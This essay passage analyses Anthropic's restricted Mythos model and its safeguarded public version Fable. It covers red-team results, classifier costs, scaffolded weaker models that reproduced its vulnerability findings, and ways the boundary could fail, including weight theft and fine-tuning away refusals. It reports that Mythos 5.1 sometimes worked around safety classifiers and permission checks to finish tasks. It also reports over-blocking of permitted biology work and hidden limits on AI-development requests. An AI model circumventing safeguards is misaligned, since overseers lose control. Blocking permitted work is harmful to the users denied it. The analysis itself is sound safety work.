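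Anthropic also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and by default it stores all traffic for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse across many requests. It runs two verification programmes, one for cybersecurity and one for the life sciences, to check organisations before giving them access to Mythos.

Since August, some customers have been able to use Mythos without controlling it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that its Claude Security product runs the model on a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. The customer cannot ask Mythos for anything else, and a person has to approve each repair. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of a tool, but the limit is enforced on a server, where the user can't delete the line of code that requires approval.

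Fable's weights contain all the dangerous abilities of Mythos, so Anthropic has to argue that its controls keep users from reaching them. Lee and colleagues would call this a control argument, and it fails if someone removes the controls. By contrast, a filtered open model is supposed to be safe because it lacks certain knowledge, and Scientist AI because it lacks goals.

How hard it is to cross the boundary therefore depends on who is trying. Anthropic can turn Fable into Mythos by changing the settings around it, with no further training. An outsider has to defeat the checks, obtain an approved account or steal the weights. Anthropic can also see many of these attempts and respond to them. It trained a new classifier within weeks of the Amazon report. The developer of an open model doesn't have that remedy. But everyone else has to trust Anthropic to keep the right settings.

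### How well the safeguards have worked

The published results are good, though most come from Anthropic or from testers it hired. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for ways past its safeguards. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a short test.

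Two outside companies sent Fable 5.1 more than 13,000 requests and never obtained a working attack from Fable alone. In four sessions they got one, but only because a second, less capable model had supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have done about as well without Fable. A third company's automated attacker tried to extract information on 200 harmful or ambiguous subjects and got something useful on two.

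One of the companies tested the safeguards for about 74 hours, much less time than a government or a criminal group could spend. Anthropic calls defeating them "extremely difficult, though not impossible". The American testing institute CAISI also examined Fable 5's safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

When Anthropic's own staff used Mythos 5.1, monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task. These and a few related incidents made up less than 0.01% of monitored responses. They matter because the safeguards were designed mainly to stop users who want to do harm, and these users hadn't asked for anything harmful.

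### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. A larger safety margin catches more attacks but also interrupts more ordinary work. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards activated in fewer than 5% of sessions, which is still a high rate given how rare attacks are.

Suppose one session in 10,000 is an attack and the safeguards trigger in 4% of all sessions. In a million sessions there would be 100 attacks and 40,000 interventions. Even if the safeguards caught every attack, 399 of every 400 interventions would affect someone who was not an attacker. Most of these people would still get an answer from Opus, so each mistake does far less harm than an outright refusal would.

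The safeguards also affect some users much more than others. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the weaker model, so a biologist might rarely have got an answer from Fable, while an accountant might never have noticed the safeguards. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% in August but still barred some dual-use work, including virology and toxicology. Most of the original biology blocks had therefore stopped work that the company was willing to allow two months later.

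Cybersecurity is harder because attackers and defenders ask for many of the same things. The classifier that Anthropic trained after the Amazon report blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted more routine programming (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). Fable 5.1 then let everyone look for flaws in source code but still blocked searches for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code and attackers often don't. This reasoning is less convincing for open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

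### Weaker models in better scaffolds

Fable's safeguards protect people only if attackers can't do the same things with another model. Big Sleep, a project of Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero, showed early on how much a scaffold could add to a model. In 2024, the project gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the tools a human researcher would use, including a code browser and a debugger. The researchers asked the model to search recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, for problems similar to one that developers had already fixed.

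Big Sleep found a previously unknown memory error in SQLite that existing automated tests had missed, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. By August 2025, Google had reported 20 flaws that the agent had found in open-source software. Gemini 1.5 Pro was far weaker than Mythos, but Google had supplied expert knowledge through the scaffold and the choice of where to look.

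Attackers can also build scaffolds. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had built one around Claude Code and used it to carry out most of a hacking campaign against about 30 organisations.

After the Mythos announcement, several security companies tried to reproduce the model's findings with other models. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by Stanislav Fort, reports tests by AISLE, the company he founded. AISLE sells an AI system for finding and repairing software flaws, so it benefits if customers believe that the system matters more than the model. Mythos Preview had found a 17-year-old flaw in a function from the FreeBSD operating system. AISLE's researchers gave that function to eight cheaper models, explained its role and asked for security problems. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters for each token and costs $0.11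 per million tokens.

The models differed more on a subtler flaw in OpenBSD, another operating system. One open model, gpt-oss-120b, worked out the full problem, but Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code robust. Rankings changed again on harmless code written to look dangerous, where some small models did better than much larger ones.

### Recognising a flaw and finding one

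AISLE's models had a much easier job than Mythos because someone had already chosen the right function. A model searching a whole codebase also has to recognise safe code. When a reader raised this point, AISLE tested six of the models on the FreeBSD function before and after its repair, three times each:

| Model | Found the flaw before repair | Recognised the repaired code as safe |
|---|---|---|
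| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The models detected the flaw in all 18 attempts but gave a false alarm on the repaired code in 12 of 18. In a large program, false alarms would overwhelm the real finding. If a codebase has N functions, one of them flawed, and a model always detects the flaw but wrongly reports a share f of the safe functions, then

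share of reports that are correct = 1 / (1 + f × (N − 1))

If f were two-thirds across 10,000 functions, a reviewer would get about 6,700 reports, only one of them correct. A repaired function is an unusually hard case because it closely resembles the flawed one, so f would probably be lower for ordinary code. But even if f were 1%, the reviewer would get about 100 false reports for each real flaw.

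A scaffold can reduce the number of false reports by testing each suspected flaw, for instance by checking whether an input crashes the program. If the tests removed 99% of the false reports, the reviewer would have about 67 left in the first case and one in the second. Fort's argument that the system matters more than the model is strongest here, because a cheap model can scan everything if the scaffold reliably discards its mistakes. His experiment did not test such a system, and he acknowledges it doesn't show that open models could find and exploit the FreeBSD flaw on their own.

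Vidoc Security, which also sells security tools, came closer to a real search. It ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in a free coding agent and gave each model three attempts at each of five cases that Mythos Preview had solved. The scaffold divided files into sections and assigned them to the model, which could also read the rest of the code. According to *Public Models Reproduce Key Anthropic Mythos Vulns*, a summary of the work, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in the cryptography library Botan every time, and Opus found the OpenBSD flaw every time. Across all five cases, Vidoc claims only that the models reproduced the findings or made progress on them.

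The models in Vidoc's test were among the best on sale to the public, so the test is evidence about models just below Mythos rather than small ones. Vidoc also knew that each program contained a flaw. An earlier American government competition involved a much wider search. Vidoc Security notes that the finalists' systems found 54 flaws in 54 million lines of code in four hours of computing. But the organisers had planted those flaws, and teams of experts had spent two years building the systems.

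Discoveries in real software are better evidence. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three published FreeBSD flaws found by AISLE and three found by Anthropic in the same release cycle. This supports his claim that a good system can compete with Mythos at finding flaws. It does not show that weak models are enough, because AISLE uses many models, including Anthropic's, and the count leaves out the money and human work behind each discovery.

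### Turning a flaw into an attack

The choice of model seems to matter more for exploiting a flaw than for finding one. Anthropic tested three of its models on about 830 starting points in open-source programs and on 50 groups of known crashes in Firefox:

| Result | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source programs: found at least a crash | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
| Open-source programs: took control of the program | 4 cases | 13 cases | 17 cases |
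| Firefox: working attacks in 250 attempts | 131 | 221 | 245 |

Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were about equally good at finding flaws, but Mythos 5.1 took control of more than four times as many programs. These tests ran without safeguards. The Firefox test also left out some of the browser's defences, so the success rates would be lower against a complete browser.

Mythos Preview's earlier success with Firefox, a rise from two attacks to 181, seems to have come mainly from the model rather than the scaffold. Xint's *You Don't Need Mythos. You Need a System* (2026) points out that Anthropic's scaffold consisted only of an isolated copy of the software, Claude Code and a prompt that amounted to asking for a flaw. Xint is another security company and, as its title indicates, it puts more weight on the system than on the model.

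Models below the boundary can therefore already do much of the work of finding flaws. Writing sophisticated attacks is harder for them, but they are improving quickly. Opus 5 wrote working attacks in more than half of its Firefox attempts, while Opus 4.6 had succeeded about twice in several hundred attempts on a similar test earlier in the year.

### Time for defenders and power for one company

Anthropic's main argument for restricting Mythos is that it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers exploit them. This makes sense because one repair by a browser's developer can protect hundreds of millions of people. The company also set up a fund of $35 million in usage credits to help secure open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers with little money to spend on a frontier model.

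The time helps only if defenders can use it, and at first Anthropic chose which defenders could. Fort worries that restricting Mythos makes a critical defensive ability depend on one company's service and discourages other organisations from using the tools they can already buy. The June suspension showed part of this danger, when defenders who relied on Mythos lost it overnight. Selling Mythos's findings through security products spreads the benefits more widely, but customers still depend on Anthropic.

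Outsiders also have trouble judging whether the restriction is necessary. Security contractors reviewed 198 flaws and agreed with 89% of Mythos Preview's severity ratings, but Schneier points out that outsiders don't know how often the model reported flaws that didn't exist. A company with this much control can also limit uses that have little to do with attacks. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 launched with hidden restrictions on requests about AI development, which Anthropic reversed after protests.

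The general release of a rival model, GPT-5.5, also weakens the case for restriction. It gives a fair reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic could safely have sold Mythos to everyone. Epoch AI, in a review of the public evidence on Mythos, mentions sceptics who note that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests and that its release caused no catastrophe. However, GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, and attackers may need months to learn to use a new model well.

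### How the boundary could fail

The most complete failure would be theft of the weights. Fable and Mythos share them, so a thief who copied the public product's weights would also have the restricted one. Anthropic's classifiers, traffic storage and vetting would not apply to the stolen copy. The model's trained refusals would remain, but the thief could fine-tune them away. Running a very large model also takes hardware that most criminals lack but a government could obtain.

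An open-weight model as good as Mythos would have the same effect without any theft. Open models are only months behind closed ones in cybersecurity, and if Anthropic blocks distillation, that can at most delay an open model from catching up.

A better scaffold could make the boundary irrelevant one task at a time, and for finding flaws it has partly done so. Anthropic can watch for people trying to get past Fable's safeguards, but it can't see someone improving a scaffold around an open model on a private machine. It might learn of the improvement only when the attacks began.
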